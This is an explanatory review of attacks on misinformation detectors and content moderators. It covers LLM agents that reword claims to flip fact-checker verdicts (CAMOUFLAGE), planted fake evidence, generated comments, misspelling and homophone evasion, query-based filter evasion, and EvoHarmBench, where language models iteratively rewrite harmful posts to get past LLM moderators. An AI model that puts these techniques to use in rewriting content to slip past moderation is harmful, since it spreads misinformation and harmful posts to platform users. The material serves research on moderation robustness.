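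| Evidence store | Holds the documents, for example Wikipedia or the web | Nobody has reported on the bridge yet, or somebody has planted a false report |
| Comparison | Decides whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or leave it open | The model takes a report that the bridge is closed as support for a collapse |

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, reports that detectors that rely on retrieval can fail on tweets and other short posts because searches return limited or ambiguous results. Breaking news is also difficult to check, because people spread rumours about an event before reliable accounts of it exist.

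An attacker needs to defeat only one of the three parts. But older attacks, which change one word at a time and check how the classifier's score changes, work poorly against these systems. Changing a word may affect the search results, the comparison or neither, and many systems return only a verdict, with no score to guide the attacker.

### CAMOUFLAGE

CAMOUFLAGE, the attack by Bethany and colleagues, requires only the detector's verdict of true or false. The attacker may submit ten versions of a claim and sees the verdict on each.

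The attack uses two language-model agents, both running on GPT-4o. The first rewrites the claim. If the rewrite fails, the second receives the earlier attempts and their results, diagnoses what went wrong and revises the first agent's instructions. An attack counts as successful only if the rewrite changes the detector's verdict from correct to wrong and passes four checks. The rewrite must score high enough on two automatic measures of similarity to the original, and a language model must rate the core claim as unchanged and the text as coherent.

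Bethany and colleagues tested the attack on 500 political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They attacked four systems:

- Perplexity's Sonar, a commercial model that searches the web.
- Verifact and ICL, two academic designs that the researchers rebuilt around Google Search.
- ClaimBuster, one of the first automated fact-checkers.

The last column of the table is the adversarial accuracy, which is the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed.

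| System | Clean accuracy | Best earlier attack | CAMOUFLAGE | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86% | 1% | 20% | 69% |
| Verifact | 82% | 2% | 40% | 49% |
| ICL | 71% | 4% | 30% | 50% |
| ClaimBuster | 61% | 27% | 97% | 2% |

The average attack success rate was 46.92% across the four systems, but 30% without ClaimBuster. ClaimBuster often returned a result of too little information, which Bethany and colleagues counted as a wrong answer because the claims were checkable. That result helps someone spreading a false claim if the platform leaves unverified posts alone, but not if it sends them to a reviewer.

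Bethany and colleagues compare their average success rate with "at most 26.56%" for earlier attacks. That figure is the best result of any earlier attack on any one system, in this case ClaimBuster. Averaged over all four systems, the strongest earlier attack succeeded about 8% of the time, so the gap is wider than the 26.56% figure suggests. However, the researchers acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because the older attacks need scores and had to be run on a stand-in classifier before the results were tried on the real systems.

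In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion used language models to rephrase low-credibility text under realistic limits on queries to the detector. According to Bethany and colleagues, this method still needs the detector's scores.

Most of CAMOUFLAGE's success came from the first agent. When it kept trying with fixed instructions, it succeeded 15% of the time against Perplexity and 95% against ClaimBuster. Revising the instructions added 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the system. The success rate was still rising at the tenth query, so an attacker with more queries would probably do better.

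The successful rewrites were between 28% and 54% longer than the original claims. Their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to college, and they used more hedging words such as "reportedly". Simplifying the text before checking it made the attack less effective, which suggests that complexity caused some of the errors. Bethany and colleagues did not measure how often a rewrite caused the search to fail and how often it caused an error in the comparison.

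### When a reworded claim becomes a different claim

Hedging can change what a sentence asserts. One false claim in the test set was that unnamed people had passed the flu off as COVID-19. The successful rewrite said there was "a narrative suggesting" this. Such a narrative did exist, so a detector that called the rewrite true was not obviously wrong. Another rewrite changed a false claim that a US senator had voted to slash Medicare spending into a claim that his vote backed measures that "could impact" Medicare allocations. At least five of the nine rewrites printed in the paper add similar hedges.

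In other examples, the rewording preserves the original claim. A false statement that Harvard pays no tax on its endowment was reworded as a longer sentence saying that the endowment was exempt from taxes, and the detector changed its verdict to true. A detector also made the opposite error, rejecting a faithful paraphrase of a true report that the United States had ordered millions of smallpox vaccines. Because these are real errors, the objection lowers the success rate but doesn't account for all of it.

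How far it reduces the rate is unknown. Three graduate students checked for changes of meaning at an earlier stage by comparing 200 claims with candidate rewrites, but they did not judge the final successful attacks. Bethany and colleagues set the automatic thresholds strictly enough to accept no pair the students had rejected. The students agreed perfectly on coherence but only moderately well on meaning, with a kappa of 0.61. Their instructions were to accept differences in style and detail as long as the core claim was the same, but whether a hedge changes the core claim is disputed.

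A hedged version can still serve its author, because someone who reads that a disaster "reportedly" happened may believe that it did. But the hedge may also make readers more doubtful, which would make the attack less effective. Researchers could test this by showing the original to one group and the rewrite to another, then asking both what they believe.

Banning the hedged version as well could block journalists who report that a false rumour is circulating and fact-checkers who are about to refute it, because both write much the same sentence.

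### Planting false evidence

An attacker can also leave the claim alone and change the documents that the detector finds. Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) tested this in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* with claims from FEVER, a large dataset of statements to check against Wikipedia. They used only claims that Wikipedia refutes or has too little information to settle. For each claim, they had Grover write ten fake Wikipedia-style articles and added them to the evidence store.

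The table gives the accuracy of three fact-checking systems.

| Evidence | CorefBERT | KGAT | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wikipedia text | 73% | 71% | 76% |
| With at most one fake sentence retrieved | 35% | 34% | 61% |
| With all the fake articles | 29% | 29% | 52% |
| With paraphrases of the claim added to genuine articles | 33% | 37% | 53% |

A single fake sentence caused most of the performance loss in CorefBERT and KGAT. The fakes mostly changed verdicts to "supported", as an attacker would want. Replacing the fake evidence with random Wikipedia text lowered performance by only about 7 points, so the harm came mainly from the content of the fakes rather than the loss of useful evidence.

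Genuine evidence gave some protection against fake documents. CorefBERT's accuracy fell from 74% to 40% on claims that Wikipedia refutes. It fell further, from 72% to 18%, on claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes, because no genuine evidence contradicted the fake documents. A rumour about an event from the past hour also has no genuine evidence to contradict it.

Ordinary web content did much less harm. When Du and colleagues replaced the fakes with 74 million documents built from real news coverage, CorefBERT's accuracy fell by less than 3 points. The systems found related articles for 99% of claims but seldom chose sentences from them, whereas Grover had generated its articles to match each claim. People also have little reason to lie about most of FEVER's claims, so real coverage of a disputed topic might do more damage.

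The attack was easier in this experiment than it would usually be. Grover worked from the exact wording of each claim, and the articles for about a fifth of the claims copied that wording. However, someone who plans to post a particular false claim would also know its wording in advance. Du and colleagues also assumed that the search would include the fake articles if their titles contained the right names. Anyone can publish such a page on the open web, but an attacker also has to get a search engine to rank it well.

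Wikipedia itself is open to this kind of editing. Du and colleagues cite an assessment that nationalist bias had contaminated its Croatian edition for at least ten years. Readers may also miss planted text. When the researchers asked people which evidence sentences a machine had written, the participants identified only 24% of the fakes.

### Checking against known falsehoods

A narrower evidence store is easier to protect. In *Toward a Safer Web*, Aldahoul and Zaki (2025) built one from 5,000 false headlines collected from fact-checking sites. Their system finds the stored headline closest in meaning to a new text, and Llama 3.1 8B then checks whether the two match.

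They tested the system on headlines that GPT-4o-mini had disguised by expanding them into long texts to summarise, turning them into multiple-choice questions, or expanding them slightly and translating them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese. With one of the three search models they compared, the system caught 95% to 99% of these texts. Translating a headline is therefore not enough to defeat retrieval when the search model covers both languages.

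But every false text in the test came from a headline already in the store. The result shows that the system can recognise a disguised version of a known falsehood, much as Meta's matching software recognises a copied meme, but the test included no new falsehoods. A false claim that matches no stored headline would normally pass. The system also wrongly flagged between 5% and 13% of disguised true headlines, far too many for a platform where most posts are harmless.

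Aldahoul and Zaki also tested Llama without the store by asking it to summarise false content, translate it or answer multiple-choice questions about it. They did not ask it to check the content, and they counted an attack as successful whenever the model did the task without warning that the content was false. They report that attacks succeeded 100% of the time with summaries and translations and 98% of the time with multiple-choice questions. When they asked directly whether a headline contained misinformation, Llama flagged 53% of false headlines and accepted 69% of true ones. That is a better measure of what this small model can do without evidence, and it is not much better than guessing.

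### Comments that change the verdict

Some detectors use readers' comments as well as the article, since people often point out that a story is false. Someone who has no control over the story can therefore change the detector's verdict by posting comments. Le, Wang and Lee (2020), in *MALCOM*, trained a program to write such comments. The training rewarded comments that resembled real ones, stayed close to the headline's topic and pushed a detector towards the label the attacker wanted.

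Attackers can use comments to make a false story look real to a detector, or to make a true story look fake so that the platform removes it. Averaged over five detectors, MALCOM's comments produced the verdict "real" in 94% of the attempts to get that verdict, and "fake" in 93.5% of the attempts to get that one.

In a harder test, Le and colleagues trained the program against one detector and used its comments on others that had played no part in the training. Those detectors labeled about 90% of articles "real", compared with an average of about 54% in the paper's baseline, which appears to involve no attack. The comments therefore changed roughly three-quarters of the verdicts that were not already "real". However, the detectors were weak to begin with, with accuracies between 61% and 78%, and Le and colleagues assumed that the detector used for training and the ones attacked had learned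 from the same data.

These results are for newly published articles with no comments yet. Genuine comments weaken the attack, but on one dataset it still succeeded at least 80% of the time with four malicious comments for every ten existing ones. For an article with 20 comments, that means adding eight, which one person with a few accounts could do.

Suspicious comments are hard to filter out because real ones are untidy too. Le and colleagues tried removing comments that contained misspellings or strayed from the topic. The spelling check removed about a third of the genuine comments, a larger share than of the comments MALCOM generated. People correctly judged whether a machine had written a comment in 61% of 46 answers, which is not reliably different from chance.

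Comments are one of several signals that an attacker can fake. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) groups them with invented user profiles, artificial engagement and bots, and describes a shift from isolated tricks to coordinated campaigns. Some of the bots it covers learn when to post and when to stay quiet to avoid detection. The way a story spreads can help detectors catch misinformation that reads well, but an attacker with enough accounts can fake some of those patterns too.

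## How moderation decisions teach authors to evade

When a platform removes a post, its author learns something about the classifier. The author can reword the post and see whether the new version stays up, often within minutes, while the platform usually needs much longer to collect new examples and retrain its model. This trial and error takes no technical skill. How quickly the author finds wording that passes depends on what the platform's decisions reveal.

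| What the author sees | What it suggests | What the author still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The site refuses the post at once | Software blocked it | Which words mattered |
| The post vanishes hours later | A reviewer, a user's report or a slower system caught it | Whether the first classifier had passed it |
| A notice names the broken rule | Which policy to write around | Which part of the post broke it |
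| Few people see the post | The platform may have demoted it | Whether the platform did anything at all |
| An appeal succeeds | A reviewer accepts this wording | Whether the classifier will flag it next time |
| The post stays up | This version passed | Whether the original would have passed too |

Evaders learn the most from an immediate refusal, because it is quick and clear, and the least from lost reach. Notices fall in between, and European law requires platforms to give reasons for many of their decisions.

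A platform can also mislead authors about whether others can see their posts. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, reposted 608 messages that Weibo, a Chinese social network, had previously censored. Weibo refused seven with a message about its rules. It reported that another 49 had posted successfully, but the researchers never saw them from the separate accounts they used for checking.

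### Spelling variants on Instagram

Instagram once responded to communities that promote eating disorders by blocking searches for some of their hashtags and putting warnings on others. Anyone can test a search block without risking an account, by typing the tag into the search box and seeing whether results appear.

Chancellor and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, studied how these communities responded, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users switched to misspelled versions of the blocked tags, and the misspellings became more elaborate over time. Posts with the misspelled tags drew 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than the wider community's posts did, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

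That headline continues "It Makes It Worse", but the study can't show that. People who bother to learn a new spelling are probably the most committed members, so they might have been more active and more unwell under any tag. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places* (2024) gives some evidence in favour of moderation. It compared discussions of eating disorders on X, Reddit and TikTok and found that people sought support in similar ways on all three. It also found that weaker moderation, as on X, allowed groups to form that amplified pro-anorexia messages. But the three sites attract different users, so this comparison doesn't settle whether moderation helps either.

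There is better evidence for how the new spellings spread. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) examined more than two million posts and found that altered spellings became more common and moved further from the original words. Newcomers drove much of the change by adopting the most heavily altered spellings, and those who did tended to stay longer. Posts with such spellings also received more likes. The spellings had become a sign of membership, so users had a reason to keep changing them even when Instagram had not blocked the previous version.

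Copying reduces the effort each user needs to evade moderation. If one person needs 200 attempts to find a spelling that works and 1,000 people copy it, the group has made one attempt for every five users. But moderators can also see a popular spelling and add it to their list. Users can respond by writing less. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that some users later stopped using hashtags or any other text that would connect their posts with the topic. A text classifier can do very little with such posts.

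Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and, when someone selects one, showing links to organisations that can help (Georgia Tech reports this among several alternatives). This would also remove the empty results page that told users which tags Instagram had blocked.

### Sound-alike characters on Weibo

Chinese Weibo users replaced censored words with others that sound the same, but a substitute that everybody uses is easy to block. Earlier research cited by Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues found that the users' substitutes were often witty but easier for a program to decode than machine-generated ones.

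Their program therefore makes a different substitute each time. The 12,166 characters in their sample of Weibo posts share only 419 basic sounds, ignoring tone, so most words have many possible sound-alikes. The program ranks these sound-alikes by how common their characters are and picks one of the top 20 at random.

To test it, the researchers posted the 608 censored messages in both their original and altered forms from 12 new accounts. They checked each post's visibility every minute for 48 hours.

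| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Posted or attempted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to others | 552 | 576 |
| Removed while the account stayed active | 31 | 177 |
| Disappeared in other ways, mainly with a closed account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

Among the posts that Weibo removed individually, the altered ones had lasted 3.94 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours. This threefold difference is the paper's main claim, but it rests on only 31 original posts. Most of the originals that disappeared did so when Weibo closed or froze an account, and the comparison excludes them. By the end, Weibo had censored about 41% of the visible posts in each group. Altering a post may have delayed its removal, perhaps long enough to spread news of a protest, but it didn't improve the post's chance of lasting two days.

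Twenty-two Chinese speakers read the altered posts and reported difficulty in under 3% of their 1,824 responses. But they correctly guessed every original word in only 30% of responses, and at least half the words in 60%. The instructions had told the readers that some words were sound-alikes, but the readers lacked the context that an author's followers would have.

Blocking every sound-alike would also block many innocent posts. The researchers estimate that the substitutes for an average keyword would match about 47,000 innocent posts a day. At 50 posts a minute, a person would need more than 15 hours to check them. Automatically blocking the substitutes for all 422 keywords in the study would catch about 20 million innocent posts a day, a fifth of everything that people posted on Weibo. These estimates assume a censor that matches keywords. A language model that uses the rest of the sentence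 could avoid blocking many of the innocent posts.

### Filters that users only imagine

In the Weibo experiment, 54% of the original posts survived, compared with 55% of the disguised versions. The researchers suggest that so many originals survived because the topics were no longer current and the new accounts had no followers. Someone who had posted only the disguised versions might have credited the disguise for their survival.

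People can easily make the same mistake with "algospeak", the respelled and invented words they use to avoid moderation on TikTok and similar sites. Suppose a platform leaves up 95% of videos that mention a certain illness. If a creator starts respelling its name, the respelling will seem to work 19 times out of 20, even if it has no effect. The one removal in 20 may persuade them to disguise the word more heavily. To find out whether the disguise matters, the creator would have to post the plain version as well, which few people would do if they thought they could lose their account.

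Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023). The creators mostly tried to predict how the algorithm would interpret a video and changed their words in advance, while trying to keep the video easy for its intended audience to find. They described the moderation they had experienced as inaccurate and partly random. Such feedback makes the real rules hard to learn, so creators also rely on one another's theories, including wrong ones. Interviews can show what people believe about a filter and why they change their language, but not which words the filter acts on.

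Once enough people respell a harmless word because they wrongly believe it triggers moderation, the respelling becomes ordinary language, and people who are trying to evade moderation can use it without standing out.

### What a score adds

An author who sees only whether a post survived gets little information from each attempt. If the platform catches a share $q$ of attempts, the average information in one outcome, measured in bits, is

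$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

This reaches its maximum of one bit when $q$ is one half. An author whose attempts fail 95% of the time gets only about 0.29 bits from each attempt, because the author already expects a removal. A score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits.

Suppose a post has ten phrases, three of them abusive, and will pass only if the author rewords all three. If the author can see the classifier's scores, ten queries are enough to reword each phrase in turn and find which changes lower the score, and an eleventh tests the three useful changes together. If the author sees only whether the post passes, all ten single changes and all 45 pairs fail without showing which changes helped, so the author has to search through 120 sets of three.

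An author can make much better use of yes-or-no answers by starting with a version that passes, with every phrase reworded. They then restore the original phrases one at a time and undo any restoration that gets the post removed. Because they start from a version that passes, each answer shows whether the restored phrase can stay. This takes 11 queries, the same number as with scores.

Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters starts with a legitimate email that passes the filter and treats it as a heavily altered version of the spam. The attack undoes one alteration at a time, as long as the email still passes. When it can't undo any more, it looks for a single new alteration that could replace two of the existing ones, and stops when no such replacement works.

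Lowd and Meek proved that the program's disguise uses at most twice as many alterations as the best possible one when the filter adds up word weights. If a disguise with fewer than half as many existed, at least one of its alterations would have to change the filter's score more than the two weakest alterations in the current version combined. The program would have replaced those two with that one and continued.

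They tested the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The program could use one of three word lists, and each row below summarises 1,000 runs.

| Filter | Words available | Median queries | Median words altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 261,000 | 23 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common | 25,000 | 34 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 23,000 | 31 |
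| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 119,000 | 10 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common | 10,000 | 12 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 9,000 | 12 |

More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more alterations than the best possible one, and none needed over 50% more. The table leaves out the runs in which the program failed to get started, which were 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the maximum entropy filter.

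If the filters had shown their scores, the program could have learned every weight with one query per word, which is about 1,000 or 23,000 queries depending on the word list. With only yes-or-no answers, it needed about 5 to 25 times as many. Lowd and Meek didn't design the program to save queries, and they expected that someone who knew more about spam could use far fewer.

An attacker can evade a filter without understanding all of it. Lowd and Meek proved that it can be extremely hard to find out whether a particular word ever affects the decision, yet their program finds a disguise that needs few changes without knowing this. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended this work to a wider family of classifiers, in which either the accepted or the rejected items form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between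 any two points in it stays inside. The number of queries again grows at a manageable rate, and the attacker never has to map the boundary. Neither proof covers a modern language model, whose response to a word depends on the words around it.

### Fifty attempts

Real accounts can't send 9,000 test posts without attracting attention. TREPAT, the rewriting attack by Przybyła and colleagues, is limited to 50 queries per text. They chose that limit because guides from companies that sell posting tools suggest that social networks allow an account 10 to 100 posts a day. At 50 posts a day, the Lowd and Meek attack with the lowest median number of queries would take one account six months.

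TREPAT prompts a language model for several rewrites of each sentence or phrase. It then breaks each rewrite into small changes, such as replacing "rise of" with "surge in", and tries them on the original text. After each step, it keeps the five versions that moved the classifier's score the most and adds more changes to them. A simpler version of TREPAT submits the language model's rewrites whole.

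The table shows flip rates against a fine-tuned BERT on the four BODEGA tasks.

| Task | Average length | BERT-ATTACK | BeamAttack | TREPAT, whole rewrites | TREPAT, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 35% | 24% | 56% | 39% |
| Fact checking | 41 words | 31% | 10% | 64% | 44% |
| Rumours | 320 words | 5% | 4% | 17% | 14% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 words | 0% | 0% | 30% | 19% |

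Without a limit on queries, BERT-ATTACK changed the classifier's decision on 96% of the news articles. Its first step takes one query per word, so on a 700-word article it uses all 50 allowed queries before it has changed anything. A language model can skip that step because it can propose a sensible rewrite immediately. The query limit therefore protected long texts almost completely against the older attacks, but much less against the newer one.

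Whole rewrites flipped the most labels but sometimes strayed far from the original, with an average meaning similarity on propaganda of only 0.54 out of 1, against 0.71 for the small changes. Two linguists compared 350 altered texts from TREPAT with the best older attack's versions. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's as closer in meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. TREPAT therefore did better than the older attack, but the comparison didn't measure how many of its texts kept their meaning, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate from it.

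Przybyła and colleagues deliberately made TREPAT require the classifier's score, so that platforms could use the program for testing but ordinary users couldn't easily use it for attacks. But CAMOUFLAGE works with only ten yes-or-no verdicts, so requiring the score won't prevent such attacks for long.

Both programs mostly start afresh with each text, but an attacker who posts every day could reuse what worked before. XARELLO, an earlier program that Przybyła and colleagues describe, does this through reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding actions that succeed. It first makes many practice attacks on one classifier to learn which changes tend to work, so later attacks need far fewer queries.

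If practice takes $T$ queries and reduces the cost of each later post from $a$ queries to $b$, it pays off after

$$N = \frac{T}{a-b}$$

posts. With invented figures of 20,000 practice queries and a reduction from 100 to 5, that is about 210 posts, which is worthwhile for a spam business but not for someone with a single grudge. If the platform replaces the classifier before then, much of the practice may be wasted.

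Bethany and colleagues decided against using reinforcement learning for CAMOUFLAGE. Reinforcement learning works best with frequent, graded rewards, but a misinformation detector may return only "true" or "false". Some versions also need to learn from a stock of successful attacks, which is what the attacker is trying to produce. Every practice attempt uses a query, and commercial services limit and charge for queries.

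### Twelve rounds against seven language models

*EvoHarmBench*, published by Jian and colleagues in August 2026, tests the whole loop against LLM moderators. It starts with the 5,002 disguised Chinese posts described earlier, sorted into 229 groups of similar posts. Five professional moderators had labelled the posts and explained what each one meant and how its author had disguised it. The program then repeats four steps for each group:

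1. A language model rewrites all the posts in the group, following one shared strategy.
2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a short reason.
3. A judging model compares each rewrite with the original and rates how recognisable the harmful intent still is.
4. A language model reads the results, works out whether the strategy disguises too little or too much, and proposes a new one. The program keeps the new strategy only if it scores higher on the same posts.

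DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model, rewrote the posts, judged the rewrites and revised them. The table's middle column shows the share of original posts that each moderator missed. The last column shows the attack success rate after 12 rounds, as a share of all 5,002 posts. A rewrite succeeds if it passes the moderator and DeepSeek rates its harmful intent at least 0.5 out of 1.

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Attack success rate |
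|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The fixed test ranks the models in nearly the same order as the adaptive one, but it makes all of them look much safer. It is completely misleading for some groups, such as one promoting gambling sites, where the moderators caught every original post but 86% of the rewrites succeeded on average. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds, so an attacker who stopped before the twelfth round would lose little.

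Every post in the collection had already escaped a real platform's moderation, so the set contains only difficult cases. The first figure, 38.4%, therefore doesn't measure how many ordinary harmful posts these models would miss. The posts are also all in Chinese, which has unusually many ways to disguise a word through sound and shape. The rise to 80.3% would probably be different in English, but nobody has yet run this test on English posts.

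The program also gets more information than most users do. It receives the moderator's reason for each decision, which might name the phrase that gave a post away, whereas a platform's notice usually names only a rule. But the program doesn't need many attempts. If it submits every post in every round, it makes 13 submissions per post, including the first, or fewer than 300 for a typical group of 22 posts. Six accounts could make that many in a day by posting 50 times each.

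A model decides whether the harm is still recognisable, so the success rate depends on that model's accuracy. People checked 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. They recognised the harm in 84% of those the model had counted as successes, but also in 77% of those it had rejected, so its rating hardly distinguished recognisable from unrecognisable harm. The model makes mistakes in both directions, so Jian and colleagues are wrong to conclude that the average success rate of 80.3% is a conservative lower bound. Applying the two percentages to that average gives a success rate between about 67% and 83%, depending on how many of the uncounted rewrites had passed the moderator. Even 67% is far above the starting figure.

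*EvoHarmBench* contains no harmless posts, so it can't measure false positives, and a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect result. The researchers told the moderators to avoid blocking too much. In the advertising category, for example, the instructions allowed vague invitations to get in touch and banned only posts with identifiable contact details. Stricter instructions might have stopped more rewrites, but it's unknown how many harmless posts they would also have blocked. The moderators may have been right to allow some of the advertising rewrites, if these were still recognisable as advertising but no longer included the contact details that broke the rule.

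Rewrites that beat one moderator also worked on others, but less well. The researchers took 1,000 final rewrites made against each of GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini and submitted them unchanged to the other two. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, compared with 72% to 77% against the model they were made for. Because these moderators already missed 32% to 37% of the original posts, the rewrites gained only about 14 to 21 percentage points on an unfamiliar moderator, roughly half or less of what they gained on the familiar one. An attacker can get some benefit from practising on a commercial model before targeting a platform that uses another, but has to make attempts on the platform itself to gain the rest.

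Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful, but this did little to protect the models from attack. The attack success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B, but rose from 91.2% to 91.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For pornography, Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 99% to 79%, but this improvement didn't carry over to the other categories. The training posts were a fixed set without the program's own rewrites, so the result is only weak evidence of how a platform would fare if it kept retraining on new evasions.

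The choice of rewriting model made far more difference. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's rewrites succeeded 73.0% of the time. Those by Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, succeeded 39.9% of the time, barely more than the 37.1% of original posts that Gemini missed. GPT-5.5's rate was 12.29%, lower than for the original posts, mainly because it refused, added warnings or removed the harmful content in 79% of cases. When it did cooperate, about 60% of its rewrites succeeded. Spammers can avoid these refusals by choosing another model, and anyone can download DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

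## What happens when the platform retrains

By the time a platform has enough recent posts to retrain its classifier, users have already adapted to the old version, so the new one learns partly from posts written to evade the old one. After the platform releases the new version, users adapt again.

### Rewriting to get under the threshold

*Strategic Classification* describes one turn of this loop as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier $f$, which accepts an item (1) or rejects it (−1). Contestant starts with an item $x$ and may turn it into a different item, $\Delta(x)$, at a cost $c$. Jury wants its decision on the changed item to match $h(x)$, the correct label of the original, so the two players maximise

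$$\Pr[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))] \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(\Delta(x)) - c(x, \Delta(x))$$

Acceptance raises Contestant's payoff from −1 to 1, so a change is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2. The paper opens with the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their home, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

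Suppose a platform blocks posts that score above 0.70, an author gains 1 from getting a post through, and the effort of rewriting reduces that gain by 4 for each unit the score falls. Lowering the score by 0.25 uses up the whole gain, so no author goes further than that. Posts that originally scored up to 0.95 can therefore get through. To stop every post that originally scored above 0.70, the platform can lower the threshold to 0.45.

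| Original post | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, scores 0.98 | Caught | Caught |
| Harmful, scores 0.90 | Author pays 0.80 and passes | Caught, because passing would cost 1.80 |
| Honest, scores 0.60 | Passes unchanged | Author pays 0.60 or loses the post |
| Honest, scores 0.30 | Passes unchanged | Passes unchanged |

The lower threshold works perfectly in theory, but only if honest authors want to post as much as evaders do. In that case, every honest author whose post scores between 0.45 and 0.70 gains by rewriting it, and no author above 0.70 does. Even then, honest authors must rewrite posts that the platform used to accept unchanged, and many don't know which words raise the score. An honest author who values a post at only 0.40 will lower its score by at most 0.10, so the platform loses such authors' posts from 0.55 up to 0.70. A spammer who values a post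 at 2 can lower its score by 0.50, and stopping that spammer would take a threshold of 0.20.

*Strategic Classification* gives an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal classifier when costs are "separable", meaning the cost of a change is the difference between values assigned to the starting point and the end point. Books and the example above fit this definition. Changes in wording mostly don't, because the cost of reaching a given sentence depends on which sentence the author started from. For general costs, the paper proves that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

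### When repeated retraining settles down

Jury moves once, but a platform retrains again and again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict. Let $\theta$ stand for the classifier's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of posts and labels that results when the platform uses that classifier. The performative risk is the classifier's average error, or loss $\ell$, on the posts that it provokes:

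$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z; \theta)]$$

Ordinary training treats the distribution as fixed. Retraining fits each new classifier to the posts that appeared under the last one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(Z; \theta)]$$

A stable point is a classifier that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best one for the posts people write in response to it. It may not have the lowest performative risk, because another classifier might lead people to write posts that are easier to judge, and retraining does not search for such a classifier.

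Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- People don't react too strongly. If the parameters move by a distance $d$, the distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon d$. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how far.
- The loss is smooth. Its slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.
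- The loss is strongly convex. It curves upwards by at least $\gamma$ everywhere, so it has one clear minimum.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that number is 0.5, a classifier that starts 0.16 from the stable point will be within 0.08 of it after one round and 0.04 after two. If the number is 1 or more, or if either condition on the loss fails, retraining may never settle.

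One of their counterexamples translates easily to moderation. Suppose a filter gives a code word a suspicion rating between 0 and 1, and each retraining sets the rating to the harmful share of recent posts containing the word. Spammers use the word only while its rating is below 0.5. When the rating is 0, nearly every post containing the word is spam, so the next rating is 1. The spammers then drop the word, only innocent uses remain, and the rating returns to 0. This cycle repeats forever, much as Dalvi and colleagues' spam filters kept swinging between two levels. The best policy is to hold the rating at 0.5, just high enough to keep spammers away. But at that rating the platform sees only innocent uses, so ordinary retraining would cut it to 0.

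Text evasion fits the theorem badly because each person's response comes in jumps, whereas the loan applicants whom Perdomo and colleagues simulate adjust their details smoothly, in proportion to the classifier's weights. In the threshold example, someone whose post scores 0.94 rewrites it, while someone whose post scores 0.96 doesn't bother. These jumps can average out across a large population in which evasion takes some people more effort than others, because a small change in the classifier then alters only a few people's decisions. Copying makes this less likely, because when thousands of people use the same successful spelling, they all drop it soon after the platform blocks it.

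The condition on curvature also fails for a neural network that the platform retrains in full, though it can hold if the platform retrains only a simple final layer. The theory also assumes that the same classifier produces the same distribution of posts whenever the platform uses it. But evaders learn from experience and get better tools, so a filter from 2021 would face very different posts if a platform switched it back on today. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that retraining a text classifier will converge, although it still might.

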